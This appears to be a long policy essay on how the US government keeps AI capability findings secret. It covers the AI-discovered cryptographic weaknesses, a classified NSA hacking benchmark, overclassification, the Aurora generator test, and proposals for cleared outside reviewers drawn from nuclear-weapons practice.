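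The public learned of the findings on December 2, when the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office jointly announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

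There were good reasons to keep the methods secret. No patch can repair the mathematics, so every organization has to replace the affected cryptography, which takes years. In a press release partly reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Anyone who obtained a practical attack could use it on that data, which no later upgrade would protect. The months of silence also gave officials time to prepare instructions for operators.

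But two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third group could too. The companies note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. Secrecy is therefore useful for gaining time, but nobody outside can say how much.

The decision not to name the affected algorithms is harder to defend. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how experts supplied their own answers. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA guidance that the discovery might be an attack on common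 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve was "broken", but cryptographers use that word even for attacks that may still require far too much computing power to carry out.

A foreign intelligence service can read the guidance as closely as Valsorda did, but the IT manager of a small utility probably can't. If Valsorda is right, withholding the name mainly kept it from the people who needed it for planning.

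The official wording added to the confusion. In its press release, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", while the joint statement denied an "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true, and the denial doesn't rule out an immediate threat to a few systems. The companies were clearer in their later statement, which denied any immediate threat to the public. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly.

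None of the public statements describes the companies' original findings as classified. If the companies made them on their own, the ownership condition suggests that the government could classify only its own copies and analysis. But *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), citing Reuters, reported on December 7 that new rules could require security clearances for such research and give the NSA a "first look" at findings. If companies accept such terms, their future discoveries could come under government control from the start, and officials could then classify them under the existing order.

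The accounts differ on how far the research has been curtailed. Constantin writes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work, and Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) attributes the planned restrictions to two people familiar with the matter. Soghoian, referring to the same Reuters report, writes that the NSA has already shut the research down. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied with the request to pause. This matters because a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, while an order to stop would need a legal basis that nobody has made public.

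The NSA has sought early access to research before. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that academics voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publication, a practice that later faded. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that this time, leading companies and independent experts argue that controls on research would themselves harm national security.

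### Objections, and a public threshold with secret tasks

Hickok objects to the classified benchmark mainly because outsiders can't tell where the threshold is, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently. Developers without clearances may not learn their own model's result, and many security professionals at infrastructure companies won't learn it either. She contrasts this with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies publish criteria and leave records that courts or independent experts can eventually examine.

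The comparison is imperfect, because publishing the standard for a safe drug doesn't help anyone poison people. But it does hold for consistency, since a company or a court that knew the rule and both results could check whether the NSA had treated two models alike, even without seeing the tasks. Hickok also doubts that foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use, which is a commercial problem for the companies the order is meant to help.

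Secrecy may also make the benchmark worse. Nguyen questions whether a classified process can keep up with models that change within months. Fewer people can suggest new tasks or notice that old ones have become too easy, so the government may test new models for outdated threats.

Export controls offer a possible compromise between secrecy and openness. The United States publishes the technical limits at which many products need a license, such as a symmetric key length of more than 56 bits for encryption. International missile guidelines apply their strictest limits to rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. Exporters can work out which rules apply to their products, while governments keep much of their intelligence about buyers and smugglers secret.

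A hacking threshold is harder to publish than one based on bits or a rocket's range, which anyone can measure, because "40% on the benchmark" means nothing to someone who hasn't seen the benchmark. The government would have to describe an ability instead, such as getting from an office network to a plant's controller without human help in at least one run out of ten, on a stated computing budget. It could also publish a few retired tasks so that companies could test themselves. Some companies would try to stay just below the threshold, but that is difficult if they don't know which tasks the testers will use.

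The arguments for secrecy apply to some parts of an assessment much better than to others, and most of them weaken with time.

| Part of the assessment | Best reason to keep it secret | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for crossing the threshold | Companies could aim just below it | From the start, if the tasks stay secret |
| Individual tasks and solutions | They teach attacks, and models could train on them | Once vendors repair the flaws and testers retire the tasks |
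| A model's score and its uncertainty | Thieves learn which model to steal | Once an equally capable model is on the market |
| Names of affected products or algorithms | Attackers learn where to look | Once operators have a replacement, or outsiders can infer the names |
| The NSA's own attack methods | They reveal how the agency gathers intelligence | Slowly, if at all |

On this view, the government is justified in classifying a benchmark but probably not a threshold. Officials who disagree should be able to identify the damage that publishing the threshold would cause, as Executive Order 13526 already requires.

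### How much information officials wrongly classify

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of classified information that fails the legal test. Most people who have studied the system think the share is large, but they rely mainly on experience and testimony.

In March 1997, a bipartisan commission that Congress had asked to study government secrecy, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, unanimously concluded that the government classified too much information and kept it secret for too long. The commission recommended a law to govern the classification system, which still operates mostly under executive orders. It spoke to officials and examined agencies' practices, but it did not have reviewers apply the legal test for classification to a random sample of documents. Its report is therefore good evidence that overclassification was widespread, but not of what percentage of documents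 was overclassified.

The well-known estimates of overclassification are mostly officials' impressions. At a House hearing in August 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, suggested that as much as half of classified information might be overclassified. J. William Leonard then headed the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, and he thought the share was higher. Thomas Kean, who had chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that about three quarters of the classified material he had read was overclassified. Rodney McDaniel, a National Security Council official under President Reagan, estimated that only a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets.

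These people had read many classified documents, but none of them had based an estimate on a sample. They may also have been counting different things. One person's "half" could include Top Secret documents that should have been Secret, while another's could include only documents that needed no protection.

In 2006, after agencies had removed records from the open shelves of the National Archives, the oversight office examined a sample of 1,353 of them. It found that 24% clearly should have stayed open and another 12% were questionable. This method is better because reviewers looked at actual documents. But the records were old and had already been open to the public, so the result can't be applied to a new test of an AI model.

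The office's figures on volume are weak for a different reason, which is that they depend on what agencies count. Agencies reported about 23 million decisions to apply existing classifications in 2008 and about 55 million in 2009, largely because they began counting electronic documents such as emails under new instructions. The last comparable count, for 2017, was about 49 million, and the office has since dropped the series. The office estimated that protecting classified information cost roughly $18 billion in 2017. This includes guards, background checks and computer security, much of which the government would need even if it classified nothing wrongly.

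The newest evidence is again testimony. In January 2022 Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote to two senators that flaws in the classification system were harming national security by making information harder to share. The Knight First Amendment Institute's September 2026 essay *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* calls overclassification "rampant" and blames administrations of both parties. Congress tried to address the problem with the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which among other things had inspectors general review their agencies' classification (Congressional Research Service, *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*).

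All of this justifies skepticism about any single classification marking, but it doesn't show what share of the NSA's AI files is wrongly classified. That share could well be lower than average, because the files contain more dangerous material than the typical government memo.

### The Aurora generator test

On March 4, 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator by sending commands over a network. The Department of Homeland Security had sponsored the test, called Aurora. The engineers attacked a protective relay, a device that opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault. They made the relay disconnect the generator, let it drift slightly out of step with the grid, and then reconnect it. Each time, the grid wrenched the heavy rotor back into step, and after a few rounds the generator was smoking and ruined.

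The department restricted the engineering details as "For Official Use Only", a label for sensitive unclassified material. In June 2007 the power industry's reliability organization, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), sent utilities an advisory with recommended steps but little technical explanation. In September CNN broadcast a video of the test, which showed potential attackers that such an attack could work. Many utility engineers still lacked the data to judge whether it would work on their own equipment. Some doubted that the test was realistic but had no way to check.

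At a House hearing in May 2008, members complained that NERC had misinformed them about how much utilities had done. NERC issued a second, more detailed alert in October 2010 and asked for regular progress reports. Many utilities tightened remote access to their relays, but Joe Weiss, a control-system engineer and longtime critic of the secrecy, argued that few had installed the hardware that would stop the attack itself. The utilities' reports to NERC are confidential, so outsiders can't determine how many generators remained exposed.

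In July 2014 the Department of Homeland Security released about 840 pages on the test by mistake. Someone had requested records on Operation Aurora, an unrelated hacking campaign against Google and other companies, and the department confused it with the test, which was also called Aurora. The pages included slides on facilities that might be vulnerable. No confirmed attack of this kind on an American utility has become public since. This weakens the case for having kept the details from utility engineers for so long, though it doesn't prove that the release was harmless, because attackers may have had easier methods.

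Secrecy was only part of the problem. The special hardware cost money, nobody had suffered such an attack, and NERC's advisory was not binding. But managers needed evidence to decide whether to pay for protection, and the restrictions made that evidence hard to get.

Officials did not need to classify Aurora's details to produce this result. Federal agencies have since replaced "For Official Use Only" with the broader label "controlled unclassified information". CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* describes a legislative proposal to let the defense secretary withhold such information from the public. Under such a law, the secretary could withhold the NSA's AI results even if they did not meet the test for classification.

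### Errors, late warnings and unaccountable officials

Too much secrecy can leave errors uncorrected, keep operators from protecting themselves, and let officials avoid explaining their decisions. These problems need different remedies. A few cleared experts may find an error in a finding if they are allowed to see it, but their review will not warn water plants. A clear public warning may help those plants without showing whether officials acted properly.

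Errors in the encryption findings are a particular concern. Anthropic and OpenAI note that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and the same applies to claims about how hard an attack is. The government's reassurance presumably depends on an estimate of how much computing power the attack would need. If that estimate is too high, systems that officials consider safe for now may already be exposed. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk publicly, with NIST rather than the NSA speaking for the government. That would let more people look for mistakes, but each briefing would also raise the risk that the method leaks.

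Operators need less detail than cryptographers, but they need it sooner. A utility that bought network equipment in September 2026 didn't know that AI companies had found new weaknesses in encryption, and it may use that equipment for many years. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, explain that the NSA aimed its December guidance primarily at classified and military networks and their contractors rather than at utilities, although the agency also tells operators to remove some methods that websites commonly use.

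A vague warning can also do harm. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade could take important systems offline. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends a "measured approach" for most users. In the same article, Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing encryption, expects critical infrastructure and other organizations short of money and staff to have the most trouble. His company would profit from faster upgrades, but Ferren's doubts about patching at water plants are consistent with his view. These operators most need to know which of their systems to replace first, but Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not specify which systems were affected.

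Accountability is a separate matter, because officials can avoid questions about their conduct even when a finding is correct and operators are warned in time. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The agency also breaks foreign codes, so it could have had an intelligence reason to keep quiet, which could have left American infrastructure exposed for years. There is no public evidence that it knew, and only people with access to classified information can find out.

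Executive Order 13526 provides for penalties, up to removal from office, for officials who knowingly, willfully or negligently classify information in violation of the order. Leonard tried to have that rule enforced in 2011, after leaving the oversight office. He complained that the NSA and the Justice Department had treated a harmless internal email as classified in their prosecution of Thomas Drake, a former NSA employee. The office rejected the complaint in 2012. Drake had faced decades in prison over that email and other documents, until the government dropped the serious charges and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

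## Having cleared outside experts repeat the analysis

A cleared external reviewer is an expert from outside an agency who has a security clearance and permission to examine the agency's conclusions. The reviewer can check a secret test much as other researchers check a public one, by reading the logs, rescoring the runs and trying the model. Executive Order 14409 allows the agencies to share assessments with researchers, but there is no public sign that the NSA has asked anyone outside government to repeat one.

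### An error that Sandia's own reviews missed

American nuclear weapons scientists have relied heavily on outside review since the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the part of a warhead that explodes, and Sandia designs most of the rest. Sandia's staff and in-house reviewers missed a mathematical error affecting a safety signal in a system that arms and fires a warhead. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it. The US Air Force then made changes to reduce the problem.

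The case comes from the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). The Academies, private institutions that advise the government on science, did not name the weapon or explain the error, so readers can't tell how serious the error was. Sandia itself chose the example to show a visiting committee that peer review works. Each of the three laboratories takes part in roughly 800 weapons-related reviews a year, and nobody has published a count of the errors those reviews missed.

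Even so, the person who found the error came from outside the specialty. The Academies also describe someone with experience in nuclear fuel, but none in weapons, who suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages. Los Alamos and Livermore both adopted the method. A panel reviewing an AI finding might likewise benefit from a control engineer or statistician who has never tested an AI model.

Los Alamos and Livermore check each other's work with different computer codes and physics models. If two teams make different assumptions and still get similar results, a shared mistake is less likely. For this reason, the National Academies recommended that the two laboratories keep their methods separate. A second team testing an AI model should therefore write some of its own tasks and tools, because rerunning the NSA's scripts would reproduce any flaw in them.

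In 1996 and 1997, two teams separately assessed the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, by studying its design, test history and inspection records in depth. The laboratories later moved to smaller reviews that they found less cumbersome. Under a process that began in 2008, each design laboratory provides a team that runs its own models and reports directly to the other laboratory's director. No funding depends on the result, which the Academies thought made the exchanges more constructive. When rival teams had criticized each other's designs for a new warhead in front of a large group of officials, both designs improved, but the experience caused lasting resentment at the laboratories.

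Congress has put parts of this system into law in the U.S. Code section *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress*. The government may set up a second team to assess a warhead, drawn from the laboratory that is not responsible for it. That team must have all the inspection and underground test data and run its own calculations and experiments. Each laboratory head must also use a "red team" that includes experts from the other two laboratories, and summarize and discuss its findings in a yearly report. No comparable law covers the NSA's AI tests.

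### Choosing and clearing the reviewers

The NSA should not choose its own reviewers, though it may reasonably object to a candidate on security grounds. The National Cyber Director could choose them, or Congress could assign the task by law. Whoever chooses should ask about each candidate's ties to the developer, its competitors and the NSA.

People can't apply for a clearance unless an agency or a cleared contractor sponsors them. ClearanceJobs (2026) reports that the latest average for a contractor's first Top Secret clearance is 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A first Secret clearance takes 197 days.

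The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives a shorter time of 60 days for background investigations for high-risk positions, including those that need a Top Secret clearance. But that figure covers only the investigation, and only the fastest 90% of cases. The intelligence agencies' own figures may also be unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, cites a 2023 review that found that several of seven intelligence organizations had not recorded or reported their processing times accurately.

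A reviewer may then need separate approval for the compartments in which agencies keep their most sensitive intelligence, and the NSA commonly requires a polygraph test. By contrast, someone who already holds a clearance can move to another Defense Department organization in about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council. This strongly favors people who already do secret work. To include anyone else, the government would have to start clearing a standing group of reviewers most of a year before it needed them.

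A cleared reviewer still has to show a need to know to whoever holds the information, which is not always the NSA. Executive Order 13526 generally lets an agency share a classified document it has received with other eligible people without asking the agency that wrote it. If CISA has a copy of an assessment, it could show that copy to a cleared reviewer, unless the NSA has marked the document as requiring NSA permission to share. If the NSA turns a reviewer down, the reviewer should ask which other agencies received the assessment and how the NSA marked it.

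### Access to the logs and the model

A reviewer who gets only the written conclusion can check whether the argument is coherent. With the logs, the reviewer can also look for scoring errors and for runs that failed because of a faulty replica. To test whether better tools would have raised the score, the reviewer needs the exact version of the model the NSA used, with the same safeguards removed. The developer has to agree to this access, because the order protects what developers hand over.

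Reviewers should decide before they start what would count as a disagreement. In the invented water utility example, the model first appeared to succeed in 6 of 40 runs. Suppose a second team repeats the test and gets 2 of 40. If the true rate were the same for both teams, a gap at least that large would still occur about a quarter of the time. If the second team also gets 6 of 40, the combined result is 12 of 80, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 24%, which still includes the 10% threshold. Reviewers may therefore learn little from repeating a small test exactly, and might do better to spend their time on the logs or on a more realistic replica.

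### Putting dissent in writing

In the 1980s, the Livermore laboratory worked on an X-ray laser, a proposed weapon that would use a nuclear explosion to power beams against Soviet missiles. In December 1983, the physicist Edward Teller wrote to the president's science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, a senior manager responsible for the work, thought this was wrong and drafted a correction. He did not send it after the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, said he preferred that he not do so.

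A year later Teller told Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, that a laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the whole Soviet land-based missile force. Woodruff drafted another letter, which called such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely". Batzel again preferred that he not send it.

GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) reports that Woodruff did present his objections to Nitze in person, for about two hours, and that Woodruff and his colleagues had made many claims similar to Teller's. Nitze left the meeting, though, without a paper he could pass on or check later. An Energy Department investigator judged that Batzel had acted within his authority, but added that fuller documentation of Woodruff's views would have made the record more complete.

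Each reviewer of an AI test should sign a written finding before the NSA responds to it. Every copy of the main report should include any dissent and the NSA's answer to it. The first page should state how many reviewers disagreed, such as one of four, so that a deputy who reads only that page will know.

### Prepublication review

Reviewers also accept limits on what they can say afterwards. People with access to compartmented intelligence sign an agreement to submit any writing that contains or may derive from that intelligence, so that the government can remove secrets before publication. Under the standard form, the government agrees to respond within 30 working days. Courts can enforce these agreements. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without submitting it for review, even though the government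 had not argued that the book revealed classified information.

An expert who already writes about AI and hacking should ask which subjects the agreement will cover and keep a dated record of what they knew before getting access. Without that record, it may be hard to show that an idea came from public research.

### Who could do the review

The strongest candidates have either the clearances or the experience with AI models, and seldom both.

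| Reviewer | Technical skill | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDC that works for the Defense Department | Hacking, cryptography and software, with cleared staff and secure computers | The department, or the NSA itself in one case | The sponsor |
| Energy Department laboratory | Control systems, replicas of infrastructure, large computers | The Energy Department or the agency that orders the work | Whichever of them is paying |
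| National Academies committee | Broad expertise, good for judging methods, but no testing facility | Usually the agency that wants the study | The agency, within the contract, which may also control release of secret parts |
| Cleared academics | Deep knowledge of a narrow field, but often no secure room or computers | An agency or FFRDC that hires them as consultants | Whoever hired them |
| Independent AI evaluators | Getting the most out of a model and reading its logs, but few clearances | Donors, AI companies or governments | The funder, or a developer that withdraws its model |

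The NSA can also stop any of them by refusing access to its own files.

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research body, usually nonprofit, that works mainly for a government sponsor. Gallo (2026) counts 41 of them in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. Because contractors run the centers, the centers can avoid many federal limits on pay and hiring. They may also see sensitive government data and companies' proprietary data that ordinary contractors don't get, which would help them review a file that contains both.

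The weapons laboratories are FFRDCs too, but the Energy Department sponsors them. The same is true of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which runs the model water plant, and Idaho National Laboratory, which carried out the Aurora test. These two are probably the best choice for a claim about infrastructure, because they know the equipment and their sponsor is not the Defense Department, which contains the NSA.

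Independent evaluators such as METR would be better at spotting a poorly tested model. Even before getting clearances, they could work with the laboratories by running unclassified tests on the same model and comparing the results. Another possibility is the British AI Security Institute, which has already tested unreleased American models. The Sandia case shows that the United States sometimes lets a British expert examine work on its most dangerous weapons, but the NSA would have to agree to share the benchmark with a foreign government.

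### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

On October 9, 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published Mingyan Liu's plan to bring federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) into the testing. Liu objects that the NSA director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order is unclear on whether the director decides individual cases, but Liu's reading fits the way the program seems to work.

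Liu names four centers: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All have secure facilities and have worked on cybersecurity or AI.

The full plan, which also appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), has five steps:

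1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmark.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns the test to a center.
3. The center tests the model on isolated computers and keeps the full logs and code.
4. It sends its sponsor a classified report on each standard, with one of three results: the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined".
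5. The NSA director reads the record and makes the final decision.

The "undetermined" result is a good idea because it lets testers report honestly when a score's interval includes the threshold. The preserved logs would also make later reviews much easier.

But under the plan, the center would run the test in place of the NSA, using a benchmark the NSA helped write, so nobody would repeat the analysis. If the benchmark didn't closely resemble real equipment, the center could follow it perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion. To get a second opinion, the government would have to give the logs and the model to another team and let that team criticize the benchmark too.

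Liu compares the arrangement to FedRAMP, the program through which the government checks the security of commercial cloud services. Outside assessors test a service, and federal officials decide whether to accept the risk. The comparison supports this division of labor, but FedRAMP's requirements are public, so a cloud company can dispute an assessor's reading of them. An AI developer without clearances couldn't do the same with a classified benchmark.

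### Whether an FFRDC can judge its sponsor

Liu argues that the centers have no stake in the outcome because their sponsors restrict outside work and AI companies don't control their income. This is convincing as far as the companies are concerned. A commercial evaluator that wants repeat business from a developer has a reason to please it, and a center with government funding mostly doesn't.

The centers are much less independent of the government. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) lists the NSA as the sponsor of the Center for Communications and Computing. If that center reviewed a benchmark result, it would be checking its own sponsor's work. The Pentagon's research and engineering office sponsors the other three. They are further from the NSA, but that office and the NSA both answer to the Secretary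 of Defense.

Federal rules require an FFRDC to be objective, independent and free of organizational conflicts of interest, and to disclose its activities fully to its sponsor. According to Gallo, the sponsor of a Defense Department center must approve all of the center's work before it goes on contract. A center therefore could not decide on its own to look into a doubtful NSA finding. Contracts last up to five years and sponsors often renew them. This protects a center from losing everything over one unwelcome report, but it also gives the center a good reason to stay on friendly terms with its sponsor.

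Outside experts' work can end quickly, as it did at the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. Congress created the office in 1983 to get an independent view of whether weapons worked, and the Institute for Defense Analyses supplied much of the technical analysis. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 service members, Defense One (2025) reported. He also ended its contractor support. The institute then received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*.

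Hegseth's memo called much of the office's work redundant, and these accounts contain no evidence that he was punishing the institute for a particular finding. But the institute's president told staff that the loss affected the whole organization, which also runs one of Liu's four centers. Its analysts now know that a defense secretary can cancel independent testing even when Congress set up the office that ordered it.

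Liu concedes that FFRDCs are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement on the present arrangement. That is probably right, since a center's staff would at least have to put their methods and results in writing. An Energy Department laboratory would improve matters further. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* separately suggests a Commerce Department center whose mission would include measuring and evaluating AI models, which might also help. The laboratory and the Commerce center would both still depend on officials who serve the President, so neither could replace a check by Congress.

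### What fits into 30 days

The government may have 30 days with a model, and a first Top Secret clearance takes about eight times that long. Any reviewer working in that period therefore needs a clearance before it begins.

Liu's plan assigns 20 to 30 staff-years to about 15 to 30 evaluations a year, with more staff to build the secure facilities and write the reports. The low figures work out to 16 people working full time for a month on each evaluation, and the high figures to 12. The total of 38 to 58 staff-years is less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress allows for Defense Department FFRDCs. Liu proposes a first-year budget of $30 million to $75 million. Liu acknowledges that these are rough guesses, but they suggest that a one-month test is feasible for a team that already has its equipment.

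A second team would have to do its work in the same month as the first. If it got the logs only on day 25, it could do little more than check the scoring. If it got the logs each day and had its own access to the model from the start, it could reread the successes and a sample of the failures, rescore them, and repeat the few runs the result depends on. It probably couldn't build a new replica of a utility's network or develop a full set of attack tools. The W76 teams needed years for their assessment, though a warhead is very different from an AI model.

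The slower work can continue after day 30 if the company agrees to keep the model available. A later finding might come too late to change the decision on that model, but it could correct the benchmark before the next model arrives. If the result is close, the company and the government could agree to a short extension, because the 30-day period comes from a voluntary framework.

### How these reviews fail

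An agency can get a favorable review by choosing reviewers who already support its program. In 1985 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that classified reviews had raised serious doubts about the X-ray laser. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) reports that GAO staff interviewed the reviewers and critics named in the article and found that they were "not outside or independent critics" but program participants or peer reviewers. According to the Energy Department, Livermore had requested most of the scientific reviews. The reviewers still identified real problems, so an insider's review is worth having. But they generally supported the program, and a reader told only that "independent experts" had examined it would have assumed they were less involved in it.

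Reviewers who see only slides can't check the analysis behind them. In April 1985 the Livermore physicist Lowell Wood briefed the CIA's director, William Casey, using nuclear test results that the laboratory later found to be incorrect. Woodruff also complained that the briefing's drawings made a theoretical idea look like a working device. Scientists at Livermore had found the measurement problem by analyzing the test data, and the laboratory reconfigured some of its instruments and briefed officials on revised figures that summer. Casey could not have found the problem from the briefing. Similarly, an AI expert who spends an afternoon looking at a chart of benchmark scores can't find a fault in the scoring program, so the NSA should not call such a meeting a review.

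Secrecy can also delay the release of a sound review for years. In the fall of 2007, a National Academies committee finished a study of how terrorists might attack the power grid. The Department of Homeland Security, which had sponsored the study, kept it classified until the fall of 2012, according to the construction magazine ENR. The National Academies' *Electric Power Grid 'Inherently Vulnerable' to Terrorist Attacks* (2012) gives the study's main warning, that an attack could black out large regions for weeks or months. The president of the National Academy of Engineering said the key findings were still "highly relevant". That is plausible for a grid built over decades, but a review of an AI model would have little practical use after five years.

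Clearing an expert can weaken public debate. Few people specialize in AI hacking, and each one who signs a nondisclosure agreement may have to avoid a subject or wait for permission to discuss it. An agency could quiet most of a finding's leading critics by briefing them, without persuading any. The government should therefore leave some capable experts uncleared, and agree with the reviewers at the start on what they may say in public, including whether they saw the logs and whether anyone dissented.

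## Using JASON and other scientific advisory panels

An agency that wants cleared experts can turn to JASON instead of recruiting them one at a time. JASON is a group of academic scientists with security clearances that has studied technical questions for federal agencies since 1960. Its roughly 70 members keep their university jobs and do most of the work during a few weeks each summer.

### How a JASON study works

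MITRE, a nonprofit that also runs several federally funded research and development centers, manages JASON under a Pentagon contract. Agencies buy studies by adding orders to that contract, each with its own question and budget. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) quotes an official as saying that this arrangement lets any government agency commission a study. The CIA and the Census Bureau have done so. CISA or the Commerce Department could also order a study of the classified benchmark, though JASON would still need the NSA's files.

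The sponsor first writes its questions and agrees on them with JASON. A team of members then hears briefings from the sponsor's scientists, asks for more material, debates it and writes a report. MITRE delivers the report to the sponsor and also handles security. Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026) lists the Pentagon's requirements for the next manager, which include a secure facility and clearances that cover the most restricted intelligence programs. A JASON team can therefore start on a secret question without the months-long wait a new reviewer faces.

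The sponsor decides whether to release the report, even if nothing in it is classified. Aftergood writes that the Agriculture Department once refused to release an unclassified JASON report on evaluating crop production, saying it was part of the department's internal deliberations.

### The 2006 study of plutonium pits

A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. Explosives compress it to start the nuclear explosion. Plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the metal, so a very old pit might not work as designed. The United States stopped making pits on a large scale in 1989, and by the early 2000s officials had to estimate how long the existing ones would last.

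The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the warheads, had accepted a pit lifetime of 45 years, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2006), a group that opposes new pit production. On that estimate, the average pit would reach the end of its life in the late 2020s. The NNSA was planning a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, and factories that could make 125 pits a year.

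In early 2004 Nuclear Watch asked Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico to sponsor a law requiring an independent review and an unclassified report to Congress. Congress then ordered a review in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2005, and JASON carried it out.

*Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the public version of JASON's report, describes how scientists from Los Alamos and Livermore briefed JASON repeatedly between July 2004 and June 2006 while preparing their own estimates. The scientists used records of old underground nuclear tests with pits of various ages, laboratory measurements, and computer simulations. To study the effects of longer aging, they also mixed a faster-decaying form of plutonium into some samples, which produced decades' worth of radiation damage in a few years.

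The NNSA gave JASON six questions. Four were about whether the research was sound, and JASON had mostly answered those in earlier classified reports. The last two were whether the laboratories had a "scientifically valid and defensible" lifetime for each weapon and where more work was needed.

The laboratories compared each weapon's margin, meaning how far its expected performance exceeded the minimum, with the uncertainty in that margin. A pit reaches the end of its life when aging has reduced the margin until it equals the uncertainty. If the margin starts at *M*₀, the uncertainty is *U*₀, and aging removes a well-known amount *S* each year, the lifetime is

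$$T=\frac{M_0-U_0}{S}$$

The calculation is harder when nobody knows *S* precisely. Take a hypothetical weapon with an uncertainty of 1 and a margin of 1.1 that shrinks by 0.005 a year, give or take 0.005. If scientists add the two uncertainties, they get a pit lifetime of 10 years. If they treat them as independent errors and take the square root of the sum of their squares, they get about 19. Hemley and colleagues warned that for weapons with small margins, the estimated lifetime depends on this kind of choice. This choice also matters for an AI model that scores just above a threshold, so a reviewer should ask how the testers combined their uncertainties.

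JASON concluded that most types of plutonium pit had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. For the rest, the laboratories had already proposed or begun fixes. The laboratories' own estimate was lower than JASON's but still far above 45 years. NNSA's *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006) puts it at 85 years or more for most pits in most weapons.

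JASON was reviewing the laboratories' work and based the final phase of its review on briefings, so it would probably have missed any error in the old test records that nobody else had noticed. But two years of briefings and follow-up meetings gave the reviewers time to find weak points. They noted that measurements of aged plutonium's strength came from slow tests, which may be a poor guide to its strength in an implosion, and that the laboratories had not yet considered some effects that might be larger and work in the opposite direction. They also wanted other experts to check the estimates for several weapons within weeks. The laboratories had largely done this by the time the public version appeared.

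The public version explains the questions, method, conclusion and remaining doubts, but leaves out the figures for individual weapons, which are in the classified report. An outside physicist could judge whether the reasoning made sense, but couldn't recalculate the lifetime of any particular pit.

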